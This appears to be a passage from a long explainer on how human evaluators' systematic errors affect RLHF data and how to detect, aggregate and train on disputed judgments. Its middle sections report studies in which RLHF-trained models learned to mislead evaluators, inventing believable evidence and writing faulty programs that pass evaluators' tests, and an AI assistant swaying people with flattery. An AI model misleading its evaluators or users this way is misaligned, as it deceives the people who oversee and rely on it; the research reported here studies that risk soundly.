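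Evaluators can agree on a wrong judgment when their error is systematic, meaning that it leans the same way across evaluators. Kappa and the ICC can't detect systematic error because they only compare judgments with each other. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the causes. AISI's framing, which builds on Irving and Askell's questions about human judges, assumes that someone could in principle establish how good an output is, and that the model knows more about the task than its evaluators do. The framing therefore fits a medical claim or a computer program better than a dispute about values.

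### Confident answers

Early evidence came from Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, who tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people find in it. They told AI models to answer cautiously or assertively and hid this instruction from the evaluators. Crowd workers marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves:

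| Tone of the answers | Crowd workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the crowd reported was real, the crowd found only about a fifth of the errors in normal answers and less than a tenth of those in assertive ones. The researchers checked 300 answers, about 60 for each of the five styles, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% in their own column could be chance. The gap between the two columns is much too large to be chance, though the researchers admit that they weren't strictly unbiased judges.

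The usual quality checks did not reveal the problem. In a related experiment with similar evaluators, the researchers sometimes included an answer to a different question, and people gave it the lower rating over 97% of the time. Agreement was good by the researchers' measure, even on factual errors. But marking errors in a pair of answers paid £0.60, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that people typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. That left little time to look up facts, which they had been instructed to do.

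People also reported more factual errors in the misplaced answers, although irrelevance doesn't make an answer false. They seem to have formed an overall impression first and let it influence how they judged specific faults. Longer answers got higher scores until they became repetitive. When evaluators checked for specific errors before giving an overall score, their scores reflected those errors more closely, so a checklist may help, but only with errors that someone finds.

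### Training that makes errors more convincing

If evaluators reward answers that merely look right, RLHF may teach a model to produce more of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks. In one, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct, after seeing the model's choice and its argument. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. The researchers used 250 questions per task and compared judgments of the same model's output before and after RLHF:

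| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | All verdicts that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preference data | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often afterwards. The evaluators didn't put in less effort. The programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests. Before RLHF, a faulty program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterwards some faulty programs passed every test and were also harder to read. On the reading task, the model trained with RLHF invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself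 less.

These results are much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than they first seemed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward model on the reading task never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The language model saw only the start of each passage during training, and according to a check with GPT-4o, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from that part. On those questions, the model had little to learn except how to be persuasive.

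In one of the three set-ups, Chandna and colleagues fixed both problems, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model had made no progress. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but again hid the passages from the reward model and cut them short, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains the lack of learning better than it explains the misleading behaviour.

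Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part of the experiment with people, so that part still shows that hurried evaluators approve many wrong answers, and more of them when a model has learned to persuade. It doesn't show how often a well-built training process produces such a model. They accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback.

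More recently, Jones and colleagues tested in their main experiments whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Participants answered the 30 questions, discussed five of them with an AI assistant and then revised their answers. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the correct answer with some participants and always for a wrong one with others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time in the fifth conversation, compared with 21% for the unreliable assistant. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no real difference between the two.

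The questions were deliberately confusing, and in the experiments behind these figures the participant had felt unsure about the last one, so people had good reason to listen. But evaluators of AI answers are usually in the same position as the group without feedback, because they judge hard cases and never find out whether they were right.

### Mistakes in experts' answer keys

A team can look for shared errors by comparing verdicts with experts' answers, but those answers may be wrong too. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions that experts wrote to test AI models. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, used one of its agents and independent specialists to audit the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the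 official answers and supported about 50%, while the rest depended on interpretation.

One reason is that the original reviewers had only a few minutes per question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy, as The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*. The exam's makers later checked a health-focused subset themselves and reported an error rate of 18%, or 25% if the experts' verdicts are counted differently. The exact figure is uncertain, but even 18% is high for an answer key.

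In a broader audit, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. The last two groups make up 73% of the questions, but not all of their answers were wrong. Some revisions corrected an ambiguous question or faulty reasoning behind a correct answer, and a question could be classed as uncertain only because the team lacked the expertise to settle it.

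AI models scored 7–10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam, and 30–40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. This suggests some of the models' correct answers had been marked wrong. But the auditors had used models' answers to decide which questions looked suspicious, so some of the gain comes from how the auditors selected questions.

Choosing questions because they are hard also concentrates the errors. Suppose experts write questions for an exam, the answer key is wrong for 5% of them, and models solve 80% of the sound questions. Keeping only the questions on which the models' answers don't match the key removes most of the sound questions but keeps nearly all the faulty ones, so the key will be wrong for about 21% of the final exam. A team that deliberately collects hard cases faces the same problem, so it should check the expert verdicts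 on those cases more carefully than the rest.

### Fuzzy tasks and shared assumptions

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and colleagues at AISI (2026) describe tasks on which even careful experts might not notice their mistakes. They call a task crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photo contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise because human judgment about them is systematically flawed.

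In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that a substance called the luminiferous aether carried light waves. They had no good evidence for it, and experiments and a new theory eventually forced them to give it up. They could correct the mistake because ideas in physics are relatively easy to test. A field may stay wrong for longer where tests are harder or come too late. The aether example shows that experts can share an error for decades, but not which judgments about AI answers are also shared errors. To identify those, researchers need cases with known answers.

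Bowkis and colleagues also warn against counting evidence as independent when it shares an assumption. Their example is ten research papers that support the same conclusion but rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong. Human reviewers add to this problem because they also share biases.

Shared blind spots can greatly increase the number of flaws that every reviewer misses. Suppose each of five reviewers misses 20% of serious flaws. If their misses are independent, all five will miss about 0.03% of the flaws. If half of each reviewer's misses are instead flaws that nobody in the group knows to look for, all five will miss about 10%, over 300 times as many. Each reviewer's miss rate is 20% in both cases, so a team that measured only individual miss rates wouldn't see the difference.

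### Evaluators who let AI do the work

Evaluators' errors are also correlated if they get their verdicts from the same chatbot. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a September report for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) found that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One contractor reported seeing AI use "all the time". Another admitted using it and shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which supplied some of the contractors, said its contracts forbid using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them.

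The report relies on a few anonymous workers and internal documents, so it can't show how common the practice is or how much it has affected OpenAI's data. But the practice could raise agreement. Suppose two evaluators agree 95% of the time when both consult the same chatbot and 65% of the time otherwise. If 30% of evaluators use it, only 9% of pairs consist of two users, and overall agreement rises to about 68%. If 60% use it, agreement reaches 76%. The team's data would look better even though fewer of the judgments were independent.

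Common quality filters could make this worse. A team that drops evaluators who often disagree with others, as Nvidia did for HelpSteer2, may keep those who use chatbots and lose some who make their own judgments. Giving an evaluator the same case twice may not expose chatbot use either, since a chatbot often gives the same verdict both times. A fourth contractor told Cox that they sometimes picked answers at random or deliberately chose the worst one. Ordinary checks have a good chance of catching that, because it lowers agreement.

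The documents that Cox obtained tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern of someone's work and not to use AI-detection tools, which they call unreliable. Warning signs include repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. These signs apply mainly to written comments, and a person who only clicks A or B leaves fewer traces. A team can add cases that popular chatbots are known to get wrong. If several evaluators make a chatbot's mistake on most of these cases, they have probably been using it.

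### Known answers, later outcomes and a slower look

Hidden cases with known answers are the most direct check on systematic error, if they contain the kind of mistake the team is worried about. Hosking and colleagues' misplaced answers showed that people were paying attention, but not that they could find a false statement in a relevant answer. For the antidepressant question, a team could alter answer B so that it tells the user to taper off over two days, instead of over weeks or months as in the advice described earlier. The team would show half the evaluators the original and half the altered version. If 60% prefer B in the first group and 57% in the second, most people aren't checking the medical content.

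Five such cases are enough to expose someone who misses most errors, since even a person who catches half of them has only a 3% chance of catching all five. The altered cases should be rare, though. AISI points out that people struggle to stay attentive when nearly everything they review is fine, so frequent test cases could make evaluators more alert than they normally are. The team also needs to verify its own answers first, given what the audits found.

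For harder subjects, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that are easy for a specialist but hard for other people, or completed research projects whose results are already known. They propose these for testing AI agents and oversight methods, but both would also work for testing human evaluators. Telling evaluators the right answer afterwards may help them judge how far to trust what they read, as it did for Jones and colleagues' participants. However, the team can't then reuse the case as a secret test.

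Sometimes the answer becomes known only later, as when a program that looked correct fails in use or a forecast turns out wrong. The team can keep the original verdicts and compare them with what happened. It should compare groups of similar cases, because a good decision can turn out badly and a single outcome proves little. The team will also see only what followed from the answer the user received. If a user read answer A and stopped taking a drug anyway, the team can't observe what they would have done after reading answer B.

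If no outcome is available, a few people can judge a sample again with much more time and better sources. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, three to five people working without a time limit supplied the correct answers. For the programs, the researchers had an average of 34 tests per problem, while evaluators in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple ones. The sample must include unanimous verdicts, because rechecking only split verdicts will never find an error that everyone shared. Even if 100 unanimous verdicts are all confirmed, the true error rate could still be about 3%.

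The team can also use cases with known answers to test whether evaluators' mistakes are independent. Suppose two evaluators each get 40 of 200 cases wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about eight cases. If they are both wrong on 24, a second opinion from this pair is worth much less than it seems. Some overlap is normal because some cases are harder for everyone. To find out whether the cause is copying or a common misconception, the team could have people judge similar cases under supervision without access to a chatbot. If the overlap remains, the team needs people with different training or sources of information.

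### More time and discussion

More time helps if evaluators know how to use it. People without a time limit produced the answer key for the reading task, while people given three minutes got more than 40% of the questions wrong. But the programmers in the same study averaged about nine minutes per program and still missed many errors, because their extra tests were ones the faulty programs could pass. Waiting before answering didn't protect philosophers from framing effects either.

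Longer reviews also mean fewer judgments for the same money. AISI asks whether people can tell which cases are worth more time, and cites research suggesting that it is best to decide quickly on both very easy and very hard choices. On a very hard choice, another ten minutes may leave someone just as unsure. A team could measure the effect of extra time by giving different groups three, ten and thirty minutes on the same cases with known answers.

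AISI also cites a study in which discussion had a large effect on groups' accuracy, but treats the value of discussion for AI training as an open question. People may defer to confident colleagues. The Delphi method reduces that pressure by having people answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's views and then revise their own. Bowkis and colleagues consider such methods useful but probably not enough for the hardest tasks, because the whole group may lack the idea it needs. Whatever the method, a team can use questions with known answers to check whether people change from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong.

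### Critiques, debates and dividing the work

An AI model can help evaluators by pointing out possible faults in an answer that they could confirm but wouldn't have found themselves. For example, an evaluator who reads "the taper in this answer is much too fast" can check a patient leaflet in a minute. But the critique may be wrong, or may draw attention to a trivial fault while a serious one goes unnoticed. Wen and colleagues note that most research on such assistance hadn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors, where people most need help.

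Letting evaluators question the assistant may give them more information, but it also gives the assistant more chances to persuade them. Jones and colleagues found that conversations with an AI were much more persuasive than a plain statement of its answer, and that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. A short critique that quotes the disputed passage and names a source is therefore safer than an open-ended chat.

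In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides who is right. Each model is meant to expose the other's mistakes, so that the judge needs to settle only a few specific points. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment in which debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. However, AISI describes earlier OpenAI experiments in which dishonest human debaters could win by using ambiguous language or making complicated arguments with well-hidden flaws. Researchers proposed cross-examination to deal with the ambiguity, but AISI notes that later experiments with people hadn't used it. A newer form of debate is designed to deal with hidden flaws, but AISI says it still needs to be tested with human participants.

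Bowkis and colleagues also object that breaking a question into smaller ones helps only if the smaller ones are easier to judge. A debate about the antidepressant answers might depend on whether a particular study of withdrawal applies to this user, and specialists could disagree about that too. The judge then has to combine several uncertain points, some of which may rely on the same doubtful assumption.

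People and an AI can also divide the work by confidence, with the AI deciding the cases where its confidence is high and people deciding the rest. Suppose the AI's confidence is high on 70% of cases, and it is right on 95% of those. On the other 30%, the AI is right 60% of the time and people are right 75% of the time. Dividing the work then gives 89% accuracy, compared with about 85% for the AI alone. This works only if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. Zhai and colleagues found a strong association between models' confidence and errors in the exam, so confidence can at least help to select cases for rechecking.

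Human confidence is less dependable when an answer is persuasive. Wen and colleagues' readers more often said they were 100% sure that a wrong answer was right after the model had been trained with RLHF. A team should therefore test the AI's confidence and its evaluators' confidence on cases of each type with known answers, and send a random sample of the cases where the AI is confident to people who can't see its verdict.

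### When help becomes over-reliance

Evaluators rely too much on an aid when they accept its wrong advice about as often as its right advice. They can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice because they are too sure of themselves. To measure either mistake, the team needs some cases where it knows the aid is wrong and some where it knows the aid is right.

Suppose evaluators are right 70% of the time on their own. With an AI assistant, they are right 90% of the time when its advice is correct and 30% of the time when it isn't. The result depends on how often the assistant is right:

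| | No assistant | Assistant right on 85% of cases | Assistant right on 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' accuracy | 70% | 81% | 66% |
| Agreement between two evaluators | 58% | 78% | 72% |

The assistant makes evaluators more accurate if it is right on more than two-thirds of cases. Below that threshold, it makes them less accurate, even though they still agree with each other more than they did without it. The same assistant could easily be above the threshold on ordinary cases and below it on hard ones, so a good average result doesn't justify using it for every case.

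A team should collect evaluators' own verdicts before they see any advice. It should also leave a random share of cases without assistance, to see whether people are losing the habit of checking for themselves. If the assistant fails the test on one type of case, such as questions about drug doses, the team can switch it off for those cases and keep using it elsewhere.

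## Combining the judgments and training on them

The simplest way to combine several verdicts on a case is a majority vote. If three evaluators are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least two of them are right is:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

The vote is right 64.8% of the time, a little more often than one person. If each evaluator is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 35.2% of the time, less often than one evaluator.

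### When votes aren't independent

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if everyone is right more than half the time and votes independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why real groups fall short of this result. Even people who never speak to each other share evidence, concepts and working conditions, so whatever misleads one is likely to mislead others. People who are right about most cases can also be wrong about most cases of a particular kind.

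Suppose each evaluator is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of cases, and 40% of the time on the remaining fifth, where something misleads them. A majority vote among thousands of such evaluators would get nearly all the ordinary cases right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong. Its accuracy would level off at 80%, and clear majorities would support the wrong verdicts.

Shared habits also reduce the benefit of extra votes on ordinary cases. Suppose each evaluator is right 60% of the time. If they always judge independently, a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time with three evaluators and 85% with 25. If half the time they all follow the same cue, such as length, and that cue is also right 60% of the time, those figures fall to 62.4% and 72%.

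A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent votes a group is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine AI models that judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

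Human evaluators' errors overlapped less in the same data. But Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so a mistake that most people share would have counted as correct.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

A team can give better evaluators more weight if it knows who they are. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating this from the verdicts alone:

1. Guess the right answer to each case, for instance by majority vote.
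2. Calculate how often each evaluator matches those guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to evaluators who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the figures settle.

The full version records how often each evaluator gives each verdict for each possible right answer. This separates evaluators who call too many ties from those who pick the wrong side.

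Suppose a careful evaluator is right 90% of the time and two hurried ones are each right 60% of the time. The careful one chooses B and the hurried ones choose A. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability that B is right is:

(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.80

The method therefore overrules the majority. It can work out who is careful because accurate people agree with others more often. If two evaluators are right with probabilities p and q, make independent errors and are equally accurate whichever answer is right, then:

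2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

In this example, the careful evaluator agrees with each hurried one 58% of the time, and the hurried ones agree with each other 52% of the time. Putting these three rates into the formula gives (2p − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64 for the careful evaluator, so p is 0.9. (This assumes that evaluators are right more often than wrong.)

The estimate can be badly wrong if errors aren't independent. Suppose the hurried evaluators both favour longer answers and therefore agree 90% of the time, but are still right only 60% of the time. Their agreement with the careful evaluator stays at 58%. The same equations now estimate the hurried evaluators' accuracy at 95% and the careful evaluator's at 59%, so the method would give most weight to the evaluators who share a bias. In Kohli's experiment, Dawid-Skene and other accuracy weights closed at most 11% of the gap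 between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, even when the weights used the correct answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that standard training assumes there is a true signal to recover when evaluators disagree. In disputes about values, there may be no such signal, but Dawid-Skene will still estimate one and rate people with a minority view as inaccurate.

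Whether a team should give some evaluators' judgments more weight than others' depends on why it asked for them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for these judgments, which can extend the developer's own, supply evidence, or carry authority. Weighting people by accuracy makes sense if their judgments are evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer describes withdrawal correctly. If people are there to represent the public, giving some of them less weight because they often disagree with the rest defeats that purpose.

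### From votes to a reward gap

Developers usually turn votes into reward scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same logistic curve as the driving game described earlier:

probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Equal rewards mean a 50% chance of preferring A. Turning the formula round gives the gap in reward that fits a given share of votes:

reward gap = ln(share preferring A / share preferring B)

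Suppose people would choose A 90% of the time if they answered carefully, a gap of 2.20, but slips and misclicks flip 20% of the labels at random. A's recorded share is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, and the gap falls to 1.05. A is still ahead, but the team needs several times as many judgments to be equally sure of that. Strong preferences shrink most, because with 20% of labels flipped no gap can exceed 1.39. An answer that everyone considers dangerous will therefore seem only slightly worse than one that 90% of people dislike.

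A team that knows the flip rate can undo the damage:

true share = (recorded share − flip rate) / (1 − 2 × flip rate)

Here that gives (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 90% again. Asking people the same question more than once can show how often their answers flip. Someone with a fixed view whose answers flip 20% of the time will give the same answer twice 68% of the time, which is the rate in the three-day repeat test described earlier.

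In the second case, nobody makes a mistake. Sixty percent of people are certain that A is right, and 40% are certain that B is. The gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The gap would also be 0.41 if everyone slightly preferred A and picked it 60% of the time. The reward model can't distinguish these two populations, even though most people in the first would think choosing B was wrong, while hardly anyone in the second would mind.

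Asking the same people again would reveal the difference, because people who are certain repeat their choice every time, while those with the weak shared preference do so only 52% of the time. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) describes a dataset in which each evaluator has their own reward function, but a single, randomly chosen person judges each pair. Such data contain no repeated judgments and no disagreements about the same pair, so the information needed to tell the two groups apart is missing before training starts.

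### What the language model then does

A small gap in reward can produce a large difference in behaviour. Developers usually penalise a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, and a setting called β controls the strength of the penalty. If training finds the best trade-off, it multiplies the odds of giving A instead of B by:

e^(reward gap / β)

Suppose the model originally gives answers A and B equally often and β is 0.1. A reward gap of 0.41 will make it give A 98% of the time. The 40% of people who are certain that B is right will almost never get that answer, even though the reward model recorded the vote accurately.

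Keeping only the majority choice makes the gap between the scores even larger. A then wins 100% of the time in the data, which no finite gap can fit, so training keeps pushing the scores apart until something else stops it.

Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly reward models favour one answer over another on held-out pairs from MultiPref. A model trained on majority labels gave the answer it scored higher an average win probability of 79% when evaluators had agreed on a winner, and 80% when their preferences diverged. Training on every vote lowered these figures to 67% and 66%, still almost equal. The models favoured one answer less strongly when evaluators had agreed that the two were tied, so they had learned to identify some pairs of similar quality.

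Even a model trained on every vote has to predict from the text of a new pair of answers how people will split. Zhang and colleagues' alternative gives each answer an average reward and a variance, which is larger if people are likely to disagree about that answer. The model treats a difference in reward below 0.5 as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a strong preference. It learns to match the share of evaluators who gave each verdict. It predicted individual preferences as accurately as the ordinary reward model and was better at detecting pairs that divided evaluators, though still far from reliable.

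### Adding noise on purpose

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) examined how much wrong labels harm small language models trained to summarise posts or continue conversations. A larger model supplied the "true" preferences, and the researchers corrupted a chosen share of them. They then measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of the original model.

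When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, corrupting another 10% of them lowered the win rate by less than 10 percentage points. Above 40%, the same change could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the labels were wrong, but did harm at 50%, when the labels contained no information.

The different kinds of noise did similar damage, but whether filtering helped depended on the kind. When errors came mostly from close pairs, discarding pairs with less than 80% confidence helped, although it removed over half the data. It didn't help when labels were flipped purely at random, because a clear pair was as likely to be wrong as a close one. Stricter filtering eventually hurt in every case because too little data remained.

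These results come from models with 770 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The filter also identified close pairs using the model that had supplied the true preferences, while a real team would have to estimate which pairs were close. And since every pair had a right answer, the experiment can't show what happens when people disagree about values.

### Do hard pairs help or hurt?

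Later findings conflict on whether hard pairs are worth training on. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split their data in half, trained models on one half and measured how badly the models predicted the labels in the other. They called the worst-predicted pairs difficult. Dropping the most difficult half of a large dataset raised the win rate on an automated test from 12.5% to 28.9% for one model and from 15.5% to 25.3% for another. Longer answers may account for some of the improvement, but it was still substantial after adjusting for length.

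Flipping the labels on the most difficult 40% of pairs didn't help, so the researchers concluded that most of those labels weren't simply wrong. They think the pairs were too subtle for the models. In support of this, the share of data worth keeping rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. Human disagreement could also explain the result, since flipping a label can't correct it if people are evenly divided over the pair.

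Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, reached the opposite conclusion. They kept only the 10% of pairs where an already trained model gave the chosen answer the smallest scoring advantage over the rejected one, including pairs where the rejected answer scored higher. This method beat five others, and it beat training on all the data in more than two-thirds of comparisons.

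They argue that the model learns most from close pairs. In this kind of training, the size of each correction depends on the probability the model gives to the wrong choice. That probability is 10% for a gap of 2.20 and 40% for a gap of 0.41, so the closer pair produces a correction about four times as large. But a larger correction helps only if the label is right. If the labels on close pairs are little better than coin tosses, nearly half of those corrections will push the model the wrong way.

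Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, tried to settle the question by assuming access to a perfect reward model. Easier pairs consistently gave better results, especially for smaller models, and the easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* found the largest gains from the hardest examples, but that result came from training with group relative policy optimisation and judging difficulty by sampling several attempts from the model before training.

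All four studies define difficulty by what is hard for a model, and none measures whether people disagree. A coding error may be hard for a small model to spot but obvious to every programmer. People may also disagree about a question on euthanasia even if a model easily predicts the majority answer. These results are therefore a poor guide to handling cases on which a team's evaluators disagree.

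### Training with reliability weights

More direct evidence comes from Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, who used individual verdicts from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They applied Dawid-Skene with three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie) and dropped every pair that the method considered a tie. They then gave each remaining pair a weight based on how far reliable evaluators agreed:

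weight = ½ × (1 + tanh(1 − H))

H is the entropy of the vote, not counting evaluators who called a tie. It is 0 when the rest all agree and 1 when they split evenly. If five evaluators are equally reliable, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two vote gets 0.51, which is still more than half as much.

The table shows how models with 8 billion parameters did on Arena-Hard, an automated test that compares their answers with GPT-4's:

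| Training on MultiPref | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training (DPO) | 43.7% |
| Consensus weights only | 42.5% |
| Dropping the pairs on which evaluators were least confident | 45.2% |
| Dawid-Skene labels only | 45.4% |
| Dawid-Skene labels and consensus weights | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from the new labels, and dropping low-confidence pairs did nearly as well as using those labels without weights. Dawid-Skene may have worked partly by dropping pairs too, because it classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% when every evaluator counted equally. Stronger weights aren't necessarily better. On another test, weighting pairs by 1 − H directly, which almost ignores a three-to-two vote, did no better than ordinary training.

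The results varied with the model and training method. With a different base model, the full method lowered the Arena-Hard score from 78.2% to 77.1%. The largest gains came with a less stable training method, and some of them only partly repaired the damage that method had done. HelpSteer2 also has no evaluator IDs, so Huang and colleagues treated all the ratings in the same position as one person's, and the reliability they estimated from them doesn't describe any individual.

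Having an AI judge pick winners is also a poor way to test whether a model handles divisive questions well. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs that divided people and 73% of the pairs where people agreed.

### Five options for a split case

The best argument for dropping a split case is that its label is weak evidence of what most people think. If the wider population is divided 60 to 40, a panel of five will side with the minority 32% of the time. Training on such a label may teach the model the views of those five people instead of the majority view. Dropping the case also takes little effort, and Huang and colleagues' results suggest that it can improve general performance.

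However, users will still ask the question. If the training data contain no difficult medication cases, the reward model will score answers to them using whatever it learned from other cases, such as a preference for longer answers. Dropping cases also shrinks the share of data on topics where evaluators often disagree. Suppose medication makes up 500 of 10,000 pairs, and evaluators split on 40% of those but only 20% of the others. Dropping every split reduces medication from 5% of the data to 3.8% and leaves only the easy cases, so the model gets no training on those where its mistakes may do the most harm. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, keeping only unanimous ratings gave by far the smallest reduction in toxicity.

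A team can avoid some of this by keeping the case and dropping only the disputed label. For example, evaluators may split over whether to give a withdrawal warning but agree that an answer recommending a two-day taper is dangerous. Pairing each disputed answer with the dangerous one gives the model clear comparisons to learn from on the same question.

Down-weighting makes sense when the disagreement is mostly noise. A 12–8 vote is weak evidence that the majority is right, and a lower weight reflects that. The team can also give less weight to people who can't judge a particular point. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well an evaluator's verdict is likely to reflect their true preferences. In a setting where evaluators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy. When people hold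 firm and opposing views, though, a lower weight only makes the model learn the majority's answer more slowly.

Keeping the full distribution of judgments lets a developer tell a weak preference from a firm division, at least if the data also includes ratings or repeated answers. An answer that half of people rate 1 and half rate 5 has the same average as one that everyone rates 3, but a developer may want to treat them very differently. With the full distribution, the developer can decide how to handle contested questions without collecting the data again.

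This needs more evaluators than most projects use. If three out of five people prefer B, the 95% confidence interval for B's share of the population runs from about 15% to 95%. With 12 out of 20, it runs from 36% to 81%.

AI models can't yet reliably fill in the missing votes. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models what share of people would give each verdict. On the most divisive items, models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers beat comparable chat models in only 18% of comparisons. Training a model to find a single right answer may make it worse at recognising that people want different answers.

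Even an accurate distribution doesn't tell the language model what to say. One possibility is to train it to give an answer that every side can accept. Suppose 60% of people put a patient's independence first and 40% put medical supervision first. The team asks both groups whether they would accept each of three answers to the antidepressant question: the referral (A), the warning (B), and the compromise (C), which gives a short warning, asks about the drug and urges the user to contact their doctor:

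| Answer | Accepted by independence-first group | Accepted by supervision-first group | Accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 95% | 56% |
| B | 95% | 35% | 71% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Training for the highest overall acceptance would favour B by one point, while training for the highest acceptance in the less satisfied group would favour C by a wide margin.

A team can discover that a prompt has several acceptable answers only if it lets people accept more than one. Chua and colleagues did this in "Hidden Consensus", a Malaysian study, and found that two or more answers tied for the most acceptances on 44 of 107 prompts. Choosing a single winner for those prompts would be arbitrary. Their example of a question with two defensible answers is when Malaysia became independent, since Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963. A reply that gives both dates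 is better than a reply that gives only one.

But Chua and colleagues didn't train a model on their data, and three people per prompt is too few to show that an answer is acceptable to every side. In some disputes, no answer is. Giving each group a veto can also produce vague answers, or protect a view that the developer has good reason to reject. Compromise answers may then score lower on automated tests. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge gave an average of 6.9 out of 10 to replies that asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and 8.5 to replies that covered several readings.

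Sending a case back is best when the evaluators split for a reason the team can fix, such as a vague question or a missing fact. The model can then learn something from the corrected case that it couldn't learn from any combination of the old votes. The extra cost can be small. Having five more laypeople spend three minutes on each of 500 cases would cost about $1,900 at $15 an hour. The team should decide in advance how many times it will send a case back, because repeating the process until the evaluators agree will eventually produce a unanimous panel by luck.

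### Choosing an option for the antidepressant case

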